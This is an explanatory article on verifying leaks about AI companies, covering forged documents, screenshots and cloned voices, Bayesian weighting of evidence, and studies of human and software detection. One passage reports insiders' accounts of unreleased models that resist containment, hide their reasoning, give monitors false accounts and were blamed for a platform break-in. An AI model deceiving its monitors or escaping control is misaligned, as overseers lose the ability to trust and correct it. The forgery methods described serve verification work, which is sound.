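# AI-generated forgeries and false insiders: verifying leaks about AI developers

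## What has to be checked when an AI company insider leaks

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, choose what they publish about their own systems. Much of what regulators and the public would like to know stays private, such as how a model behaved in internal tests, what the rules let a chatbot say to a child, or what a chief executive wrote to employees. Some of it comes out in leaks, when someone passes non-public information out of a company without its permission. The usual source is an insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor with first-hand knowledge of the company. Some insiders also hand over artefacts, which are files offered as evidence, such as a document, a screenshot, a recording or a photograph of a staff badge.

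People posed as insiders and forged papers before computers existed. Generative AI, the software that writes text and makes images and sound on request, has made false insiders and forged papers much easier to create. One person with a chatbot can keep up a persona (an invented or stolen identity) over time and produce documents for it in a plausible house style. Reporters and anyone else who must decide whether to act on a message from "an engineer at Anthropic" therefore have more to rule out than they did a few years ago.

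### Three separate questions

A checker has to ask whether the source is an insider, whether the artefact is genuine, and whether the claim is true. People easily confuse these questions because a convincing answer to one feels like an answer to the others. Authentication establishes that the source and the artefact are what the source says they are, but not that the content is true. Checking the content requires corroboration, which is support from evidence independent of the person who made the claim.

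Genuine files can surface without any insider. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in March 2026, close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were in a store that anyone with some technical knowledge could query without logging in. Some described an unreleased model as the most capable the company had trained. Fortune magazine asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to assess the material, and told Anthropic about the problem. Anthropic closed the store, blamed human error in its configuration, and acknowledged that it was testing a new model with early customers. If a stranger had found the files first and offered them to a newspaper while posing as an employee, the documents would have been genuine and the story true, even though the source was not an insider.

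A genuine document can also contain a disputed number. In November 2025 Reuters published figures from internal Meta papers, in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The case concerns advertising, not AI, but it is unusually well documented. Meta staff had estimated that 10.1% of the company's 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accepted that the estimate was the company's own but called it "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later arrived at a lower number, which he declined to give. Reuters found some support for the wider charge of lax enforcement when it looked up five advertisers that one internal report had named as that week's worst for scam complaints. Two of the accounts were still live more than six months later, but this cannot show whether the 10.1% estimate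 was right.

An anonymous post about Llama 4, the language model that Meta released in April 2025, has been only partly corroborated, and its author's identity is unconfirmed. The author claimed to have resigned from Meta over the model. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reproduced the text, which alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing the test sets of various benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) into the late stages of training. Training on the test questions inflates a model's scores. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true", as VentureBeat reported. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and, in The Decoder's summary, that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A named insider thus confirmed that the published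 scores were misleading, but he described a different method, which neither confirms nor refutes the allegation about test sets. The post also passed on a rumour that a Meta vice-president had resigned for the same reason, which would be hearsay even if the author did work at Meta.

The remaining combination is a real insider with a false artefact. For example, an employee might read an alarming memo, be too afraid to copy it, and ask a chatbot to produce something that looks like it. The employee's claim may be accurate, but the file is a forgery, and the company can discredit the whole story by proving the file is fake.

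### Who checks, and why AI developers are hard to check

Reporters do most of the checking that the public sees. They can hold a story back, look for a second source and question the company. Organisations that give whistleblowers legal or practical help often meet the source earlier. They first need to know whether the person is an insider, because they are about to give advice, spend money and perhaps introduce the person to others who are at risk. Unlike either, a regulator with jurisdiction can compel a company to produce the original record, which removes the need to trust a copy, but it must first have grounds to open an inquiry.

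Politicians often rely on press reports. A letter to Meta from Senator Markey's office quoted the company's internal chatbot rules "according to Reuters" and based its criticism on them, so if Reuters had been fooled, the senator would have been too. Members of the public are in a worse position because they usually see a post or screenshot before anyone has examined it. When a supposed whistleblower at a food delivery company went viral in January 2026, hundreds of thousands of people engaged with the post and some news outlets lent it credibility before journalists exposed the supporting evidence as AI-generated (Jones, 2026, *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*).

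Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to checking a leak from an AI developer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hide their reasoning or give human monitors a false account of it. Outsiders can't repeat those tests because they don't have the models, so they can check only peripheral details. An unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills also attributes the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. Those events corroborate the claim about the models' power and part of the claim about weak control, but they don't show how often a model deceives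 its monitors. The companies' replies help a little. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's mentioned delays in training a recent model to allow more security work. Neither reply, as Mills quotes it, disputes the sources' description.

More than two dozen sources are hard to invent, and an employer would find it hard to single out any one of them. But if a claim concerns one experiment, perhaps only five or ten people saw the result. Those people form the source's anonymity set, the group within which an observer cannot tell who the source is. When the set is small, a reporter can ask few of the source's colleagues for corroboration, and asking any of them could reveal the source to the company. Asking the press office a precise question carries the same risk.

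The technical content of a leak also has to be checked. Users could try Llama 4 and complain that it performed badly, but they could not tell from its answers whether it had been trained on test questions. To find out, they would need the training records and someone able to read them. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the reporter who exposed the hoax admitted lacking the technical knowledge to see that the forged report was nonsense. Real papers from AI laboratories are also full of formulas and unfamiliar terms, so a bad forgery and a real paper can look much the same to a non-specialist.

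### Two leaks that held up

On 14 August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the article as reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent it questions earlier that month. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Meta left other passages that Reuters had flagged unchanged and declined to provide the revised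 document.

The deletion is stronger evidence than the statement, because a company can misspeak about a file a reporter describes by phone, but it cannot remove paragraphs from a document it does not have. Confirming that the document was Meta's also confirmed most of the claim, which was that Meta's rules had permitted these conversations. How the chatbots behaved in practice required separate evidence, and Reuters could point to earlier reporting by the Wall Street Journal, which had found Meta's chatbots flirting or engaging in sexual roleplay with teenagers. Stone conceded that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently.

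The other leak came from Anthropic. In late February 2026, the company's contract talks with the US Department of War broke down because it refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI then struck its own deal with the department. Within hours Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote an angry post for employees, and on 4 March it reached the press through The Information, a technology news site. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei had described OpenAI's approach to the deal as "safety theater" and public statements by its chief executive, Sam Altman, as "straight up lies".

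Confirmation took one day. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, acknowledged the post, apologised for its tone and denied that Anthropic had leaked it or told anyone else to. Amodei added that the post was six days old and out of date, and that it did not reflect "my careful or considered views". The statement does not reproduce the post, so it does not confirm each quoted phrase, but Amodei apologised for the tone and disputed none of the wording, which leaves little room for doubt. Confirming that Amodei wrote the post does not settle whether Altman had lied.

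Neither company's confirmation depended on who had leaked the material. Once a company confirms that a document is genuine, readers do not need to know who the source was. When a source offers testimony without a document or other artefact, readers have to rely on the reporter's judgement that the source is who they say they are.

### How cheap forgery weakens evidence

Most leaks come with no such admission, at least at first, and the person checking has to decide how much a document should count for. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the arithmetic. In its odds form it reads:

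posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that a source is genuine are the probability that it is genuine divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before new evidence arrives, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the source is genuine divided by its probability if the source is false. Posterior odds equal prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio: P(G|E) / P(F|E) = [P(G) / P(F)] × [P(E|G) / P(E|F)], where G is a genuine source, F is a false one and E is the evidence.

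The figures in this example are invented. One in five people who contact a newsroom as AI company insiders is genuine, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Half of the genuine sources can supply a detailed internal report. If forging one takes weeks of skilled work, perhaps 1% of hoaxers can supply one too. The likelihood ratio is then 50% / 1% = 50, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 50 = 12.5, and the probability that a source with a report is genuine is 12.5 / 13.5, or about 93%. If AI tools raise the share of hoaxers who can supply a report to 40%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.25, the posterior odds to about 0.31, and the probability to about 24%, which is only slightly higher than the 20% probability without the report.

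Counting heads gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such contacts, 200 are genuine and 100 of those send a report. In the first case 8 of the 800 hoaxers also send one, and in the second 320 do. Most of the damage comes early, well before forgery becomes universal:

| Hoaxers who can supply a report | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a source with a report is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 93% |
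| 5% | 10 | 71% |
| 10% | 5 | 56% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 40% | 1.25 | 24% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% |

Nobody has measured the real percentages, but the direction of change is clear. The food-delivery hoaxer's report was 18 pages long, and Platformer pointed out that such a document used to look credible largely because it would have taken so long to make. A forger can now make one in minutes and a staff badge in seconds.

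Easier forgery can also lower the prior odds that a source is genuine. If it doubles the number of hoaxers who write in, those odds drop from 1:4 to 1:8, and a source with a report that 40% of hoaxers could forge has about a 14% chance of being genuine. Lacking a report also becomes weaker evidence against a source. At the original 1:4 odds, a source without a report falls from a 20% chance of being genuine to about 11% if only 1% of hoaxers could produce one, but to about 17% if 40% could. Genuine insiders who cannot safely copy anything therefore lose less credibility.

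All these probabilities are about the source. A checker who reaches 93% has good reason to think the person works where they claim to, but still has to check whether the person is right.

A second file of the same sort does not make up for this loss. A checker can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one takes into account the evidence already counted. Someone who has generated a report can also generate a matching badge, so after the report has been counted, the badge's ratio is close to 1. It may even fall below 1, because a frightened employee has reasons to withhold a badge photograph that a hoaxer lacks. A colleague's unprompted description of the same project is stronger evidence than either file, provided that the colleague is real.

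## Forged internal documents

The best-documented case of an AI-forged leak concerned a food delivery company rather than an AI developer. In January 2026, someone posing as a software engineer at the company reached millions of people through Reddit, then sent reporters a forged badge and a forged internal report. Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, published both with an account of the conversation, so readers can follow the deception step by step.

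### The food-delivery hoax

A new account, Trowaway_whistleblow, published the post on 2 January. Its author claimed to be about to leave an unnamed delivery company and accused it of slowing down standard orders to make priority orders look faster. The company supposedly also charged customers a "regulatory response fee" and spent the money lobbying against drivers' unions. The worst accusation was that it gave drivers a "desperation score". Drivers who accepted every $3 order without hesitating scored high, the author wrote, and the software then stopped offering them better-paid work.

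Many readers found this easy to believe because delivery companies had a record of real misconduct, including Uber's use of a secret system to evade law enforcement. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* reported that the post drew more than 87,000 upvotes and roughly 5,000 comments on Reddit, and more than 36 million views on X.

Newton messaged the author through Reddit and gave a contact on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The author replied nine minutes later. The source wanted above all to stay anonymous, and complained that other news organisations had asked for too much personal information. Newton promised to try to protect the source's anonymity but asked for proof of identity. The source offered, and then sent, a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred. When Newton asked for anything else that would support the allegations, the source said they were afraid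 of getting caught, then agreed to look.

The next morning the source sent an 18-page report titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It carried the name of an Uber "Marketplace Dynamics Group", a date in October 2024 and the word "Confidential" on every page. Most of it described the AI system behind the desperation score, with charts, diagrams and formulas. Towards the end, it described a plan to use Apple Watch data to find drivers in distress, who might accept lower pay, and another to listen through drivers' phones for crying or arguments. Newton admitted that the report was convincing at first.

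The source then pressed Newton, saying that other reporters had the report too and asking when the story would run. Newton asked whether any current or former colleague could help explain the report. "Not really," the source replied. That answer made Newton suspicious enough to upload the badge to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Gemini can detect an invisible watermark that Google's image tools add to their output. According to Gemini, Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. Newton told the source that the conversation could not continue without a name and a LinkedIn profile. The source wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

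Other reporters had received the same material. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes Alex Schultz of Hard Reset, who also exchanged Signal messages with the source and concluded that the aim was to defame Uber Eats by getting a journalist to publish a libellous scoop. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-author of Indicator, a newsletter about digital deception, assumed it was a prank. The source disappeared without giving a name, so the motive remains unconfirmed.

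### What gave the forgery away

The report supported every allegation in the Reddit post, including those that had nothing to do with the score. It was a paper about the design of a software system, but it also contained a long passage on evading regulators, with a reference to Greyball, a tool Uber once used to hide from them. In a real company, different teams handle these subjects and write about them in different files, so an insider would probably have needed several documents to prove all the claims.

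Newton showed the report to a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who found various mistakes. The engineer explained that companies run experiments and describe the findings in narrowly focused documents, and that they do not put sinister plans for exploiting people and evading regulators in writing. Meta's genuine chatbot rules weaken that last point, since they explicitly allowed romantic conversations with children. It is more useful to ask whether anyone needed the passage to do their job. Meta's staff and contractors needed written rules to know which answers to accept, but nobody designing a system to allocate drivers needed a chapter on regulators.

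Another clue was that the Reddit post was in clean English, while the source's messages to Newton and comments on Reddit contained frequent errors. AI-text detectors disagreed about the post, according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. The badge also had the wrong name, "Uber Eats" rather than "Uber", as Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* noted.

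A more careful forger could avoid most of these signs. Anyone can run their chat messages through the same model that wrote the post, and somebody who had worked at Uber, even briefly as a contractor, would know what the badge looks like. A mismatch in style can also mislead a checker, because a genuine engineer writing in a second language might ask a chatbot to polish a public post and then type private messages unaided.

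The report's excessive scope is a different kind of error because it probably came from the forger's request. A better model given the same request might produce the same bloated report in better prose. A more patient forger would ask for a dull four-page summary of one experiment, which would support only one allegation but give a former engineer much less to object to.

Checking a leak against facts outside the forger's control is more reliable, because better image or text generation cannot change those facts. Harry Campbell, who runs a website for gig drivers, pointed out that the post was wrong about priority delivery. Customers who pay the fee get their food first when a driver is carrying several orders, as Restaurant Business reported, so the company does not need to slow the other orders down. The forger could have avoided this check by leaving the claim out, and a forger who knows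 the company will know which claims to omit.

### Imitating an AI developer's documents

A forger targeting an AI developer would have plenty of real material to copy. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities, test results and risks, and safety policies that set out what they will do as models become more dangerous. Outside evaluators release their own reports on the same models. Anyone can give a chatbot several of these documents and ask it to write a fake unpublished one with worse results. Fewer internal memos are public, but chief executives publish essays that show how they write, and the press has quoted real memos, such as Amodei's angry post about OpenAI.

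An "early draft" of a published system card would be especially easy to fake. The forger could copy the published text and add one damaging paragraph that the company had supposedly cut. A checker might be reassured that nearly everything else matched the published version, but the match is no evidence for the added paragraph, because anyone can copy a public document. Leakers have mixed real and false material before. Newton recalled the emails that Russian military intelligence released shortly before the 2017 French presidential election, in which genuine messages made the fakes look more authentic.

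Some internal material, such as a bug tracker entry, an experiment's settings file or a chat about a failed training run, has no public counterpart. It is harder to imitate but also harder to check, because a reporter who has never seen a real example has nothing to compare it with. A former employee can help, as the engineer helped Newton, but someone who left two years ago may not recognise the current tools and code names and could mistake a genuine file for a fake.

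Outsiders can check some of the claims in these documents. If a memo describes an instruction that makes a public chatbot refuse certain questions, anyone can ask the chatbot those questions. If it answers them, that is weak evidence against the memo, since the company may have changed the chatbot since then. Reporters can compare the names and job titles in a document with public profiles, and check a claim about a new data centre against planning and electricity records. They can also wait to see whether a model comes out on the date in the document, but a correct date shows only that the source had good information, and early customers and business partners may know release dates too.

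The most serious allegations about AI safety often can't be tested this way, because they concern unreleased models or warnings that executives supposedly ignored. A forger who knows something about the company could write a two-page memo on these subjects containing nothing an outsider could contradict. Real working documents tend to contain incidental details that a checker can ask about, such as reviewers' names, links and ticket numbers. But a frightened insider may delete these details for protection, so their absence proves little.

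### How well people and software spot forged documents

Researchers have mostly run tests on receipts and financial documents. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with 47 genuine PDFs, such as bank statements and tax forms. AI agents replaced the names, addresses and account numbers to create 134 forgeries for three fictitious loan applicants. Three experienced loan reviewers each received one applicant's files, and nobody told them about the alterations. In 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%), the reviewers raised a concern that pointed to a real edit.

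All 14 detections came from identifying numbers that disagreed, such as two versions of an account number in one statement. Reviewers also complained of cropped-looking transactions and inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same features. They caught 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, 5 of the 78 that contradicted another file in the package, and none of the 31 without a contradiction. Three freelancers paid $25 or $30 are a poor guide to what a determined reporter would find, and because the packages contained no unaltered files, the experiment cannot show how often such reviewers doubt genuine ones. It suggests that comparing files with each other is more useful than studying their appearance, and that people seldom do it thoroughly.

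An earlier study, *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), mixed 935 AI-made receipts with 300 real ones. Thirty people rated how realistic the receipts looked, and counting low ratings as verdicts of "fake" gave an accuracy of 79.7%. The best of five AI models, a version of Claude, reached 96.2%, largely because it noticed sums that did not add up. Grok 4 caught almost every fake but also flagged 90% of the real receipts, which would make it useless to a newsroom. Both this experiment and the one on loan documents came from Scam.AI, which sells fraud detection and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

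The same kind of check can expose a forged evaluation report. Suppose the report gives a model a 36% success rate on 40 tasks, with one attempt at each. Fourteen successes would be 35% and fifteen would be 37.5%, so 36% is impossible. With five attempts at each task, 72 successes out of 200 would give exactly 36%, so the checker has to know how the test worked. A forger can avoid such errors by calculating the figures properly. To estimate how much this would reduce detection, Zhang and colleagues ignored every detection that rested on arithmetic alone. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of fakes it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, fell only from 0.975 to 0.918, because it had also flagged other faults, such as implausible addresses.

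People do worse against newer image generators. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether 136 members of the public could tell real from AI-made pictures of the kind people submit in civil disputes, including receipts. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than guessing on the two strongest generators. Four AI models never labelled a real picture fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a human accuracy of 50.1% on small edits that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 made to receipts and forms.

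Detectors built to identify AI-generated images perform unevenly. *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 12,095 text-heavy images, including tables and screenshots, with all the fakes generated by GPT-Image-2. Four detectors scored between 50% and 58%, mainly because they classified most of the fakes as real. The fifth scored 89% but did worse after the images underwent JPEG compression, which reduces file size by discarding detail. Many messaging apps also compress images, so a forwarded screenshot may be harder to judge than the original.

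Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, built a larger test with 27,000 AI-made document images from 13 generation methods. Half the images in each test set were real, so guessing would score 50%. The best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2%. The team then trained its own detector on real documents and copies that one older image model had reconstructed, and tried it on generators it had never encountered. Accuracy depended heavily on the generator:

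| Test images | Best existing detector | Detector trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents from Seedream 4.5 | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| Whole documents from GPT-Image-2 | 51.2% | 83.9% |
| Whole documents from Nano-Banana-2 | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| Digital files edited with Qwen-Image-Edit | 39.1% | 65.6% |
| Digital files edited with Nano-Banana-2 | 36.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of all 17 test sets | 70.2% | 85.3% |

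The rows for digital files are the most relevant to leaks, because screenshots and exported memos are made without a camera. A checker who does not know which generator a forger used cannot tell whether the detector's accuracy is closer to 99% or 36%.

Image detectors cannot help if a chatbot wrote the memo and the forger laid it out in an ordinary word processor, since no image generator was involved. They can be used when the leak is a picture, as in a late 2026 case that did not involve an AI developer. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo* (2026) relied on four online detectors to assess a picture of a supposed US Homeland Security memo about Apple devices, and one indicated that OpenAI's tools had made or edited it. In another case from the same period, also unrelated to AI developers, the evidence was the text of an alleged call between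 the French president and the British prime minister. Lead Stories' *What We Know About Alleged Transcript Of Telephone Call* (2026) reported that both governments called the transcript fake, but governments might also deny a real one.

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that image models copied the look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features, and concluded that people may overestimate the risk. The finding does not apply well to leaks, because internal memos usually lack the security features that officials know to look for in a passport. None of these experiments tested reporters on a forged company memo, so the error rate for that task is unknown.

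### The cost of disproving a fake

Mantzarlis called large language models "weapons of mass fabrication", arguing that hoaxers can now produce evidence credible enough to deserve review, at a scale that was not possible before. Mantzarlis also argued that the delivery hoax took up hours Newton could have spent on real leads. A hoax can therefore do damage even if nobody publishes it. Mantzarlis added that Russian influence operations such as Operation Overload deliberately waste journalists' time in this way.

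In the earlier invented example of 1,000 supposed insiders, 100 genuine sources supplied a report, and the number of hoaxers who did so rose from 8 to 320 as forgery became easier. If each report takes six hours to check, the newsroom's total rises from 648 hours to 2,520, or from about 6.5 hours to 25 for each genuine report. A newsroom without that much time has to ignore some sources, including some genuine ones.

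Platformer, The Verge and Hard Reset each dealt with the source of the delivery hoax, and each had to work out separately that the evidence was false. If they had shared their findings early, one watermark check could have been enough for all three, but reporters chasing a scoop rarely share it with competitors. The source exploited this competition by telling Newton that others already had the report.

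Reporters can also explain away warning signs. In a case with no reported use of AI, hoaxers planted fake "top secret" government papers around London. Novara Media's *The Weird Story of the Climate Hoaxers* describes a reporter who noticed that the text seemed to copy another organisation's work and that the classification was far too high for the contents. But the reporter wondered whether one office stamped everything top secret, and worried about missing a real story.

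The companies also had to respond. Fortune (2026) noted that DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, had denounced the practices described in the post even though its legitimacy was in doubt. DoorDash also published an article, written partly for AI chatbots to draw on, explaining how it differed from the company in the post. Its head of corporate affairs told Axios that the company would have responded the same way if it had known about the forgery. Pixel Envy warned that people who are too quick to believe such a story create confusion, which weakens the well-documented case against the delivery platforms.

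Newton responded that the old rules of journalism still work, such as getting a second source and distrusting a story that seems too good to be true. The sequence of events supports that, since the source's failure to name a colleague prompted the watermark check. If the image tool had left no watermark, Newton would have lacked proof of forgery but would still have had no second source and no name, and by Newton's own standard no good reporter would have published on that basis.

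These rules prevented a false story but saved little of the time that Mantzarlis was worried about, and Newton expected similar hoaxes to become harder to catch. The rules can also prevent a true story from being published. An AI company employee whose experiment only five people saw might have good reason to answer "not really" when a reporter asks for a colleague's name.

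## Forged screenshots and cloned voices

Leaks from AI companies sometimes consist of informal chat. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), for example, drew on internal OpenAI messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. The easiest way to copy such a conversation is to take a screenshot, which needs no special access, but screenshots are also among the easiest artefacts to forge.

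### What a screenshot records

A screenshot copies the pixels on a display at one moment. A server stores the conversation itself, along with the account that sent each message, the exact time and, on some services, the earlier wording of edited messages. The app shows only part of this record, and nobody can tell from an image of it whether the server ever held those words. Many services let users change the name that appears above their messages. The image file may include a creation time, but anyone can alter it and many messaging apps remove it.

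Forgers could make convincing screenshots long before image generators existed. The main web browsers have developer tools that let users rewrite the text of a page on their own screen. A forger who changes "approved" to "rejected" and then takes a screenshot gets the right fonts and spacing, because the real site's code drew them. Someone with no access to a company's chat could set up a free workspace, create accounts with executives' names and photographs, and write every message. Neither screenshot would show signs of image editing, because the forger faked the content before capturing it. Forgers can also fake a dashboard of a model's test scores by entering invented numbers, which it will plot the same way as real ones.

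A screenshot of a chatbot can also mislead even when the model did write the words shown. A user can tell the chatbot to answer the next question with a particular sentence, then crop that instruction out of the picture.

Image generators removed most of the remaining work. A forger can ask for a picture of an internal tool they have never opened, or for a slightly blurred photograph of a laptop, as if a nervous employee had taken it with a phone. They can also change one number in a genuine image, and people in the experiment on receipts and forms did about as well as chance at spotting small edits. A careful forger could already make a screenshot that was hard to fault. As with forged reports, the main change is that many more people can now do it, so a screenshot is even weaker evidence than before.

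### Two fakes about AI developers

In January 2026, a picture spread on X that appeared to show Claude telling a user that it had banned them and reported them to the authorities. Anthropic said the message was not real and denied banning legitimate accounts, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude “Banned and reported to authorities” message isn’t real*.

Anthropic's denial settled the matter for most purposes, and nobody outside the company could have settled it as firmly. An outsider could compare the picture with real suspension notices or point out that no other user had reported the message, but neither check would prove that Claude had never displayed it. A company can show a message to a handful of accounts and withdraw it the next day. The person who posted the picture could have offered better evidence by logging in to the banned account while a reporter watched.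 Without that, readers had to weigh an anonymous picture against a denial from a company that would also have had reasons to deny a real message.

A genuine notice from Anthropic also circulated as a picture. In April 2026 Peter Steinberger, creator of the AI tool OpenClaw and by then an OpenAI employee, posted a photo of a message suspending his Claude account over "suspicious" activity. *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude* (2026) reports that he had the account back within hours. An Anthropic engineer said the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw, which disputed a possible reason for the suspension but not that it happened. The image itself was no better evidence than the January fake, but it was more credible because a named person with a reputation to lose had posted it and the company could look up the account.

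The other fake dates from 18 June 2024, when an X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian propaganda bot. The bot had apparently run out of credit for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and revealed its Russian-language instructions to argue in support of the Trump administration. OpenAI investigated and concluded in *Hoax* (2024) that its models could not have produced the message and that somebody had apparently written it by hand.

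Two of the clues were public. The message imitated JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, but broke its strict rules about brackets and quotation marks. It also got the model's name wrong. Anyone could have found both errors with a free JSON checker and OpenAI's public documentation, and somebody published a debunking while the post was spreading. The errors show that the text was not a raw reply from OpenAI's service, but they do not quite rule out a bot, because a badly written program could garble a real error message before posting it.

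OpenAI filled that gap with its own account records. It linked the X account to an OpenAI account, probably in the United States, whose user had been asking the models for argumentative replies on subjects from motorcycles to whether the earth is flat. The X account had been posting AI-written replies, but apparently to provoke arguments, and there was no sign of a Russian operation. Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's account records, so they have to trust the company on this part.

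The original post received only five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, and OpenAI had to take those counts from a screenshot. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, so most readers saw a copy and could not easily check the account's earlier posts, which showed it quarrelling with everyone.

The forgery left public clues because it imitated the output of a documented product. Readers could not check a forged conversation between two OpenAI executives, or other internal material, in the same way.

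### What to request beyond a screenshot

A reporter can ask the source for material that takes more effort to forge, but each request also exposes more about the source.

A forger needs a working imitation instead of a single image to fake a screen recording in which the source opens the app, searches for the conversation, scrolls through it and clicks on the participants' profiles. AI coding tools can build a clickable copy of a chat app, and a forger can also fill a free workspace with invented members without writing code. A live session is harder to fake if the reporter chooses what to open, because the forger cannot prepare for every request. Both methods show the reporter the source's list of channels and any notification that arrives. Even if the source's name is blurred, the list may be unique to one employee. A company laptop may also log the use of recording or screen-sharing software.

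The messages before and after the disputed one show whether it was quoted out of context. They also contain more facts to check, such as whether an outage that someone complains about happened that day. A chatbot can write forty messages as easily as one, so the number of messages doesn't prove they are real, but each extra one gives a forger another chance to make a mistake. Sharing messages from several channels can identify a genuine source, because the company knows who belongs to each channel. If a source passes on messages from three channels with 400, 60 and 25 members, the source probably belongs to all three, and perhaps only four people do.

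An export is a file that a service produces from its own records, including account numbers and precise times that a screenshot leaves out. Slack, for example, labels each message with the number of seconds since 1970, so a checker can compare these timestamps with the displayed times. But a forger can make them match with a short script, because an ordinary export is editable text with no digital signature to reveal changes. Some tools can produce a signed transcript of what a website sent, but the source has to run them while connected to the site. Exporting a whole Slack workspace normally requires administrator rights, so sharing such an export narrows the possible sources to a few people.

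For a conversation with a public chatbot, a share link is often better than an export. The link opens the conversation on the company's own website, which shows that the company's server holds it. The page may omit instructions saved in the user's settings, and the company can see which account created the link.

A second participant's copy of the conversation may be the best evidence, because it can come from someone independent of the source. Chat apps show each person a slightly different view, with their own unread markers and their own messages laid out differently, so two participants' genuine screenshots should not be identical. But a forger who knows the app can produce both views and can also pose as the second participant. The reporter should therefore reach that person through a number or address that the source did not supply. If only two people took part in the conversation,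 contacting the second reveals who the source is.

### How voice cloning works

A voice-cloning system learns from recordings of many speakers how voices differ. When it receives a short sample of a new voice, it calculates numbers that describe the voice's characteristics, such as pitch and tone. A text-to-speech model then reads out any typed sentence in a voice with those characteristics. Other systems convert an impostor's speech directly into the target's voice while keeping much of the impostor's timing and emphasis, which is useful on a live call.

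In March 2024 OpenAI said its Voice Engine could recreate a voice from 15 seconds of speech, but it held the product back over safety concerns (Fortune, *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice*, 2024). Other companies were already selling the technology. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) describes a January 2024 robocall in which a cloned President Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. A magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month.

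Live cloning has become easy too. In August 2026, staff at Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, set up a convincing real-time clone in about 15 minutes with open-source tools and ordinary hardware. Executives of AI companies are easy targets because they have given hours of interviews. A less prominent engineer might appear in only one conference talk, but that still provides far more than 15 seconds of audio.

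### What listeners can hear

Barrington and colleagues tested whether people notice cloned voices. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 speakers from each speaker's first two clips, then had each clone repeat what the person had said in other clips. One group of 304 listeners, who weren't told that some voices were artificial, heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time.

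Tang and Groh (2026) asked the same question on a larger scale in *VIPBench* and got lower numbers. They collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners about 100 public figures, and made the clones with a different commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3.

| Pair of clips | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (share of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
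| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

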